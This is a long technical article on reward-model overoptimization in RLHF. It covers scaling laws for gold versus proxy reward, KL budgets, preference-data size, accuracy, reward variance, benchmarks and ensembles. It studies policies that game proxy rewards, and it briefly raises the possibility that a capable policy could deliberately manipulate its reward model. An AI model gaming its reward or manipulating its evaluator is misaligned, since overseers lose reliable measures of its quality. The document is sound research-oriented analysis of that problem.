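Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when their data stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves.

This was a genuine prediction, but it extended the curve only from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2, even though the experiment needed 60 times as many responses.

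They also checked the reinforcement-learning formula by fitting it to the low-KL part of each run and extrapolating. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward with either method. Of the two rewards, developers can observe only the proxy during ordinary training, so they can't use the formulas to find the gold-reward peak from it.

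### Larger reward models have a smaller loss coefficient

To test the effect of reward-model size, the researchers held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the proxy's size. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every proxy, so only β changed. With both methods, β fell as the proxy grew.

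When α is constant, a smaller β means that the peak is both higher and further from the base policy. Improving the proxy therefore moves K* in the reinforcement-learning runs, before anyone counts the cost of computation. (The researchers also varied the amount of training data, and more data gave better gold scores, though the coefficients followed a less tidy pattern.)

The best-of-n formula could easily give the opposite impression. Replacing d with √K turns it into

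R = α√K − βK

This has the same form as ρσ√(2K) − cK, the net gain in the Gaussian example, where c was the computation penalty per nat. Someone who saw only the fitted curve might conclude that β was that penalty.

The β in Gao and colleagues' formula can't be a penalty for computation, because they didn't include one. It measures the gold reward that the responses lose. β also fell as the proxy grew, whereas a computation penalty would have risen, because a larger proxy takes more compute to run. If computation were the reason to limit the KL budget, a better proxy would justify a larger budget by raising the gain, and the loss per nat would have no reason to shrink.

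The constant loss per nat also occurs only with best-of-n. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the loss averages β(log d)/d per nat, which falls from 0.32β at 25 nats to 0.15β at 400. If the loss per nat were a property of KL divergence itself, one would expect it to follow the same pattern under both methods.

Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves as a measure of ordinary noise. They attribute β mostly to errors on unfamiliar text, and they think it declines because larger reward models are more robust. This interpretation fits the proxy-reliability rationale well, but the experiment didn't separately measure how accurate the proxies were on the text that the optimized policies wrote.

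The reinforcement-learning formula also leads to a prediction about refreshing the proxy. Suppose a developer splits the training into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, the gold reward becomes

R = d(α − β log(d/k))

This multiplies d* by k and K* by k². In the third row of the table, two rounds would move the peak from 55 nats to 218. New labels don't reduce the computation required, so the whole improvement would come from a more reliable proxy. Gao and colleagues left the two assumptions for others to test and expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

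### Two policy sizes, nearly the same peak

As the previous section noted, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters when both were optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy, although a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started with better responses and improved less. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how much the proxy overestimated the policy, was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

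The result makes sense if K* mainly depends on how far the proxy can be trusted. It is also some evidence that computing limits don't explain the peak. Generating a response with the larger policy takes about five times as much computation, so a developer with a fixed computing allowance for best-of-n could draw only a fifth as many responses. That would reduce the KL budget by about 1.6 nats, but the measured peaks hardly differed.

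But the experiment can't show that computation is irrelevant to the best budget, because the gold scores don't account for it. Suppose a larger policy has the same K* of 4 nats as the policy in the first row of the table but gains half as much gold reward, which requires both α and β to halve. If we subtract 0.1 units of gold reward per nat for computation from both policies' scores, the best budget is 1.4 nats for the smaller policy and 0.7 for the larger one. A bigger deduction for the larger policy would widen the difference.

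The comparison involved only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, from the same model family, so the peak may not be in the same place for a policy a hundred times larger. Gao and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model, and that their scaling laws could then fail.

### When the gold model is wrong

The following answers show what can happen when gold scores come from a neural network. Gao and colleagues asked the 1.2-billion-parameter policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to pick the best of n answers.

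| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward jumps up and down, so no single prompt gives a reliable peak. More worryingly, the gold model scored a long-winded answer about potholes slightly higher than the riddle's correct answer, a sponge. Judged by its scores, optimization had recovered by n = 30,000, though most people would say it had peaked at n = 10.

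Random mistakes like this would mostly average out over many prompts, but mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxy would not. For example, if both models overrate confident-sounding answers, optimization produces more of them and both scores go up. The measured curve would then fall too late or not at all.

To illustrate the possible error, suppose the gold scores follow the second row of the earlier table, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.10. If shared mistakes hide a further loss of 0.05 per nat, the gold score peaks at 9 nats but the real quality of the responses peaks at 4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models is a reason synthetic results might not carry over to people.

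It also complicates the finding about reward-model size. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, and the largest proxies were much closer to the gold model in size. A larger proxy might do better partly because it copies the gold model's quirks more closely. Copying those quirks would make the proxy more accurate within the experiment, but it wouldn't help someone optimizing for human approval.

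Even human labels can differ from what people really want. The researchers mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiment measures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not this other mismatch.

### Curves that stop too early or start badly

An experiment can also miss the peak by stopping at too low a KL. Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt, which corresponds to 8.0 nats. If the true peak were at 9 nats, as in the second row of the table, they would see gold reward only rise. Their highest value would be 0.897, close to the true peak of 0.900, but they would not know the KL at which the peak occurs. With a better proxy (β = 0.05), they would also underestimate the peak's height, because gold reward reaches only 1.3 by 8 nats and does not peak until 36 nats, at 1.8. Stopping too soon affects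 the best proxies most, so it can make the benefit of a better proxy look smaller than it is.

The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at zero KL, which would mean that responses improved at an unlimited rate with the first tiny step away from the base policy. Gao and colleagues recognized that the formula probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs an extra coefficient, but the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was close to the logarithm anyway.

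This would matter little for describing only the part of the curve near its peak, but α and β are fit to the whole run, so points near zero can shift both. Because K* depends exponentially on their ratio, it is safer to read the peak directly off a run that goes well past it than to calculate it from the coefficients.

### Replications up to 2026

The rise and fall in gold reward has appeared in several other experiments. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results on WebGPT, a project in which a language model answers questions with the help of web pages. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reproduced the pattern in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* with openly available OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Averaged over three PPO runs, gold reward rose and then fell under the standard method. The gold model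 and proxy again came from the same family, so they could have shared errors.

Some replications cover only the rising part of the curve. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports an open reproduction of the Reddit summarization work, in which policies with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. This confirms that the gains from training are reproducible, but not that they end at a particular KL divergence.

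Aouad and colleagues come closer to repeating the best-of-n experiment. Their gold model is a Llama-family model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Using different families reduces the risk of shared errors, though reward models from different developers can still learn the same biases from similar data. They measured the best gold reward within their range of n on 128 new prompts, using Gao and colleagues' averaging formula. Their results are therefore more informative about the peak's height than its location.

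Gold reward doesn't always fall, so developers shouldn't expect every run to end in an obvious collapse. As the first section described, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that it levelled off under a small KL penalty. This plateau doesn't contradict the earlier curves, since the penalty may have stopped the policy before the decline.

In the most recent large experiment, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that picked the better of two stories. "Answer-only" judges gave just a verdict, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. The policies learned from these verdicts through online DPO, which trains directly on pairs of the policy's latest responses. A judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold model, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo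 ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Some runs showed clear overoptimization. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge and a policy of the same size, the gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by training step 460. Larger judges usually helped. For a 4-billion-parameter policy with answer-only judges, the average of the five best gold ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. With thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,488 against 1,437). The smooth improvement with size that Gao and colleagues found may not hold for every kind of reward model.

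The policy-size results are harder to reconcile. Under a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the gold rating peaked at around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. This looks like the effect Gao and colleagues expected but did not find, in which larger policies exploit the proxy sooner.

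However, the number of training steps doesn't measure KL divergence. If the larger policy moved much further per step, all of these policies could have peaked at the same KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policy moved less per step, which would widen the discrepancy, but they used PPO and a different kind of reward model. Settling the question would require plotting the new runs against a reliable measure of KL. Raychev and colleagues had only partial KL records, some of them smoothed, and they don't claim to have found a safe limit.

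Many of their best runs also peaked very late. With answer-only judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating at step 450, and the 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge did so at step 460. The ratings stop at about step 460, so these might not be peaks.

The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In the run that paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. A reader who saw several of these stories would presumably have rated them lower, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect repetition across prompts. The researchers then used another, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from the answer-only and thinking runs. The answer-only stories won only 42 of 80 comparisons, although the gold model had rated them much higher.

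## How preference data and reward-model accuracy affect the budget

Developers can improve a proxy by making the reward model larger or by collecting more comparisons. How much more KL does the extra data justify?

### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

In 2022, Gao and colleagues held the reward model at 12 million parameters, varied the number of comparisons it was trained on, and optimized against each resulting proxy with best-of-n and PPO. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

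Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers measured this with validation loss, which is lower when a reward model gives more probability to the correct labels on held-out pairs. Giving each label a 50% probability results in a loss of 0.693. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, and those trained on 8,000 had a loss of 0.655. For a model that is equally confident about every pair, those losses correspond to being right about 56% and 64% of the time.

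Small datasets also mean fewer training steps, which could have explained the threshold. The researchers tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which takes as many steps as one pass through 8,000. The gold reward didn't change, and the loss only fell to 0.684, so the threshold depended on the number of distinct comparisons rather than the number of steps. Using larger reward models didn't lower the threshold much, though the researchers warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

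The gain and loss coefficients changed less regularly with data than with reward-model size, so the experiment gave no formula for K* in terms of the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had hoped for a simpler rule, that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of the mix of size and data that produced it. They found weak evidence for this by comparing validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000. But that comparison covers only one point on the curve, 5.9 nats from the base policy, and two proxies with the same gold reward there could still peak at different KL distances.

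### Choosing among compared responses

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tried to supply the missing formula, starting from a very simple model of preference learning. The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come later.

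The base policy chooses a suitable response without knowing anything about the rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. An optimized policy can use the comparisons. Its gain is the amount by which its average gold reward exceeds μ, and Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget and the data each impose a ceiling, and the lower ceiling applies.

The KL ceiling is the σ√(2K) bound from the previous section, and it comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the response,

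average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of exp(f) under π₀)

Let f be t × (gold reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Gold rewards are Gaussian under the base policy, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest version.

The data ceiling comes from counting. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only μ from those. It therefore can't do better than always picking the best compared response that suits the prompt. Call that response's advantage over the average Z, and set Z to zero if every such response is below average. Since exp(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − μ)) over these responses,

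average of exp(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. For example, if M = 600 and p = 0.01, only about 12 compared responses suit the prompt, and the gain can't exceed 2.3σ however much KL the policy uses.

This argument gives an optimistic ceiling for the policy. The ceiling would be the same even if annotators revealed the exact gold reward of every response they compared, so noisy labels make it harder to reach but don't lower it.

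Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when K and M are large. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses about M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws e^K of the suitable responses at random and keeps the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats of KL. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well once M is large enough.

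### A budget that grows with the logarithm of the data

A policy that always picks one particular response out of m equally likely ones is log m nats from the base policy, so a budget of roughly log(2pM) is enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow like log(pM). For best-of-n, where K is roughly log n − 1, this means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons would double n and add about 0.7 nats to the budget.

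The rule doesn't provide a starting point, because nobody can observe p for real prompts. The following table gives the KL at which the data ceiling replaces the KL ceiling as the limit.

| Comparisons | p = 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 2.6 nats | 0.8 nats |
| 4,800 | 9.2 nats | 4.6 nats | 2.4 nats |
| 38,400 | 11.2 nats | 6.6 nats | 4.4 nats |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 8.7 nats | 6.4 nats |

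Each row has about eight times as much data as the one above it, which adds roughly 2 nats in every column, but the columns differ by up to 7 nats. A developer could use the rule to adjust a known good budget for a larger dataset, but not to choose a budget from scratch.

Aouad and colleagues warn that raising K faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. A bigger problem with this advice is that the theorem doesn't imply that gold reward ever falls. Their constructions that come close to the ceiling use a proxy equal to the posterior mean of the gold reward. As an earlier section explained, optimizing further against such a proxy never lowers expected gold reward. It levels off, and additional KL adds nothing.

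If that were the only effect, saving computation would be the only reason to stop. The theorem doesn't establish whether optimizing past log(pM) wastes computation or makes the responses worse because the proxy scores them incorrectly, so a logarithmic budget is compatible with either reason for stopping.

### Testing the law with 300,000 comparisons

The researchers then tested whether real reward models follow the predicted pattern. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each. The 70-billion-parameter gold model compared the responses in 300 separate pairs per prompt, making 300,000 comparisons in total. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

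For each proxy, the researchers took the peak height on the 128 test prompts, with n up to 8,192, at ten values of M from 600 to 300,000. They fitted the formula a + b√(log M) to these heights, where a and b are free constants. It fitted very well, with R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, ranging from 0.947 to 0.992 across proxies, optimizers and noise levels. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a formula based on √M and 0.571 for one based on M.

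The pattern held with exponential tilting as well as best-of-n, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The gold rewards weren't quite Gaussian. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions were skewed to the left, with more unusually bad responses than unusually good ones.

This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root in particular. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a formula based on log M did about as well as one based on √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies, the square-root formula did better when the labels were noiseless. With noisy labels and tilting, neither formula did clearly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy.

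The two formulas are hard to tell apart because M varies by only a factor of 500, so log M doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. If a log M curve and a √(log M) curve start and end at the same heights over this range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. An experiment would need a far wider range of M or very precise measurements to distinguish them.

The experiment is also less closely connected to the theorem than the fit suggests. In the simple model, a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared. The experiment used entirely new prompts, so annotators had not compared any of the 8,192 candidates, and a proxy that behaved exactly as the model assumes would have produced no gain.

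Separate pairs are a problem for the theory too. If each response appears in only one comparison, the policy can learn only whether that response beat one random opponent. The winner is on average 0.56σ better than a typical response, so the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, however large M is. The growth in the experiment must have come from the reward models generalizing to new responses, which the theory leaves out. √(log M) is therefore best seen as a good empirical formula suggested by a simple model.

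Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so datasets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts may not bring the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and policy training to future work. Their tilted policies are reweighted samples from the base policy, so unlike a policy trained with PPO, they can't drift into text that the base policy would almost never produce.

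### Peak height doesn't determine peak KL

The fits also describe the height of the peak, but a KL budget depends on the KL at which the peak occurs. Aouad and colleagues plot full best-of-n curves for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they don't report the KL at which any curve peaks or fit a formula for K*.

Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the peak's location K* equals its height divided by β, so the height alone doesn't determine the location. If more data lowers β and leaves α unchanged, K* is proportional to the square of the peak height. A peak height proportional to √(log M) would then make K* proportional to log M, as the advice assumes. But data might also affect α. The coefficients in this table are made up.

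| Proxy | α | β | Peak height | Peak KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 nats |
| More data, if only β changes | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 nats |
| More data, if α and β both rise by half | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.90 | 4 nats |

The extra data raises the peak by the same amount in both cases but justifies a larger budget in only one. Gao and colleagues' data sweep doesn't show which case is more realistic, because neither coefficient followed a clear pattern. That K* grows like log M is a reasonable hypothesis, and testing it would only require reading K* off curves like those Aouad and colleagues have already measured, with a larger n if some of them are still rising at 8,192.

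### Held-out accuracy

The number of comparisons is only an indirect measure of proxy quality. Developers more often look at accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model prefers the right response. In the Gaussian example from earlier sections, accuracy is all they would need, because it depends only on the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

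A correlation ρ of 0.4 between the proxy and gold rewards gives 63% accuracy, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 80%. One could therefore calculate ρ from the accuracy, then use ρ to calculate the gold reward at any KL.

Real reward models are less predictable. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each one as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward a policy achieved when it optimized the proxy instead of the gold model.

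Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this result under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the proxies by accuracy also ranked them by this result. Accuracy is therefore a useful predictor, but policies trained against equally accurate proxies could end up with quite different gold rewards.

Wen and colleagues also found that the shape of the curve varied with the labels used to train the gold model. Gold reward hardly fell as KL increased when the labels were unflipped, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when 15% of them were flipped. This difference appeared even among pairs with similar accuracy, so a budget based on accuracy alone would have been the same whether or not there was a clear decline to avoid.

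They also tested whether calibration predicts the outcome better. When a calibrated reward model gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 70% of the time. The standard measure of calibration error had a rank correlation with the outcome of only 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument about calibrated proxies, because the test covers only average calibration on ordinary responses.

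### Benchmarks designed to predict overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to build a better accuracy test. They used math problems, where the correctness of the answer can serve as the gold reward instead of a neural network. For each of 14 public reward models, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proxy and gold curves. They defined the degree of overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve.

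Measuring the degree of overoptimization takes more than 500,000 generated responses per reward model, so the study compared 16 designs for a benchmark that would predict it with less computation. The table shows how well reward models' scores on four of these designs predicted the degree of overoptimization for one of the two policies.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | R² |
|---|---|---|
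| One, written by a person | One, by a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The design in the top row, which the popular public benchmark RewardBench uses for math, predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass by recognizing style instead of correctness. Optimizing against such a model would soon produce wrong answers in the right style. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* likewise found only a weak correlation between RewardBench scores and the results of optimization.

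A measure can predict the degree of overoptimization without predicting K*. In the Gaussian example, with proxy and gold rewards on the same scale, the measure equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 0.25 at ρ = 0.8 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.4, yet gold reward never peaks in either case. The measure captures how much the proxy overstates the improvement, which can be a lot even if optimization never makes the responses worse.

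Kim and colleagues also found that the benchmarks that best predicted this measure weren't the best at predicting results under PPO. One design with an R² of about 0.9 for the degree of overoptimization had an R² of 0.74 for PPO, while another design reached 0.83. They recommend using the measure to check a benchmark, not as a target.

Newer general benchmarks vary in how well their scores predict performance after optimization. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its scores and best-of-n performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences. Its rank correlations are only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the two benchmarks it was compared with did worse. These correlations can help a developer choose between reward models, but they don't indicate how far to optimize against the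 chosen one.

### Reward variance changes the speed

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, not on how far apart it scores them. If it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, reinforcement learning gets very little signal. The researchers measure the spread of scores with reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound tenfold.

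Their main experiment used a large public reward model as the gold reward and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons between the base policy's own responses and comparisons between responses from an existing dataset. They also made an artificial proxy that ranked every response correctly but narrowed the gaps between their scores. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

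| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the base policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the base policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward. The correlation for accuracy was negative, largely because the set included a perfectly accurate proxy that the researchers had designed to improve gold reward slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect proxies improved gold reward faster than training on the gold model. With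 longer training, the proxies lost their advantage because gold reward levelled off sooner than it did with the gold model, and sometimes fell.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy reward for every policy, but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate. Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy could train another slowly.

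The three-response example from the first section shows why variance affects training speed but not necessarily K*. If we divide all the proxy rewards by ten, tilting with λ = 1 moves the policy by only 0.003 nats instead of 0.32. But tilting with λ = 0.1 now gives the same policy that λ = 1 gave before, so the curve of gold reward against KL doesn't change. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale, so the differences in their experiment came from how well each model separated likely responses, but the effect on training speed is similar.

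Reward variance therefore affects the KL budget mainly when the budget is meant to limit computation. A proxy with low variance needs more training steps per nat. In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.8, the proxy's errors and computation each caused a loss of 0.2 per nat, and the best budget was 2 nats. Doubling the computation loss lowers the best budget to 0.9 nats, but gold reward still peaks at 8 nats. Variance matters much less for best-of-n, which doesn't use gradients. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

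Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Each nat of KL therefore yields more gold reward with a more accurate proxy, and the gains may also continue to a higher KL. The finding doesn't imply that a better proxy calls for a smaller budget.

### Accuracy on optimized responses

If the proxy-reliability rationale is right, K* should depend on how quickly the proxy loses accuracy as the policy moves away from the base policy. A test on ordinary responses can't measure that. Suppose two proxies each have a correlation of 0.8 with gold reward under the base policy, so both score 80% on held-out comparisons. If errors on unfamiliar text reduce gold reward by 0.2 per nat for the first proxy and 0.1 for the second, gold reward peaks at 8 nats for the first and 32 for the second.

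Several results suggest that it matters which responses developers measure accuracy on. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on proxies that were accurate on the existing dataset but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test for best-of-n compared middling responses with bad ones, while the most informative test for PPO, which pushes the policy further, compared very good responses with middling ones. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance on an optimized policy's summaries, which fits the same pattern.

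But sampling test responses from the base policy isn't enough. When Wen and colleagues built a test entirely from responses by the model they were about to optimize, the test's rank correlation with the outcome rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. K* depends on the responses the policy produces after optimization, which this test didn't include.

A more direct test would collect responses at several KL distances from the base policy, have people or a gold model compare them, and measure the proxy's accuracy at each distance. The distance at which accuracy on the policy's latest responses approaches 50% is a natural candidate for K*. None of these studies checked whether this distance predicts the peak.

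## Ensembles and other cautious reward models

Developers can't easily measure a proxy's accuracy on optimized responses that nobody has labelled yet, but they can use disagreement between reward models as a rough substitute. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons give a response very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong about it. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and a cautious ensemble lowers the scores of responses its members disagree on. If KL limits exist because the proxy is unreliable, a policy trained against a cautious ensemble should need a less strict limit.

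### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores R₁(y), …, Rₖ(y) that k reward models give to a response y:

Mean: R(y) = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(y)

Minimum: R(y) = min Rᵢ(y)

Variance penalty: R(y) = mean − w × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and w controls how heavily disagreement counts. In this made-up example, the fifth member badly overrates a poor answer.

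| Answer | Scores from the five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Poor | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Excellent but unusual | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.52 |

Between the good and poor answers, the mean picks the poor one, and the other two rules pick the good one. The mean would also have picked the good one if the fifth member had given the poor answer 3.0 instead of 5.0, because averaging divides one member's mistake by five. The last row shows the drawback of the minimum, which ranks an excellent answer below the good one because one member underrates it.

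Taking the minimum also requires scores that are comparable across members. Bradley–Terry training determines only the gaps between scores, so each member can have its own offset on each prompt. If one member's scores on a prompt are all 10 points too low, the minimum is always that member's score and the other four have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that developers often overlook this correction, and that offsets can look like disagreement.

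Lowering a score when ensemble members disagree is a crude way to pull scores for unfamiliar text back towards an ordinary value. Each member simply fits the same comparisons, and nothing in the training reliably does this. If the members' scores were a fair sample of what the gold reward might be, the penalty would be unnecessary and the mean would be the right rule, since a proxy equal to the posterior mean of gold reward needs no reliability penalty, as an earlier section explained.

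The theory can also support rewarding uncertainty instead of penalizing it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a Bayesian derivation that treats exp(r/λ) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the possible values of the reward r. The effective reward is then λ log E[exp(r/λ)]. For Gaussian uncertainty, this equals the mean plus variance/(2λ), so uncertainty raises the score when λ is positive. A negative λ turns the bonus into a variance penalty and gives the formula that Ortega and colleagues used for someone who distrusts the stated odds of a gamble. The weight w therefore expresses how cautious the developer wants to be.

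### Five-member ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data from the same pretrained model, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

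With the 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n, ensembles finished with up to about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. Gold reward didn't decline under the minimum or the variance penalty at any n up to 12,500 (a KL of 8.4 nats), but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. The two cautious rules therefore raised gold reward at the same KL and moved the peak out of the measured range. The evidence about the peak comes mainly from the noisy labels, because a decline was hard to find without label noise even for single reward models.

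Ensembles still helped when the proxies were larger. With noisy labels at n = 12,500, the variance-penalized ensemble beat single reward models of the same size on 61% of prompts for the 7-million-parameter proxies, 58% for the 44-million ones and 74% for the 1.3-billion ones.

PPO was a harder test for the two cautious rules. In 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, they reduced the decline in gold reward but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.01 eliminated the decline with no notable loss of gold reward. Single reward models trained on noisy labels needed λ = 0.2 to eliminate it, and this larger penalty substantially reduced the final gold reward.

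The researchers also found that, with noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with w = 0.1. Optimizing the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed.

### The twentyfold gap

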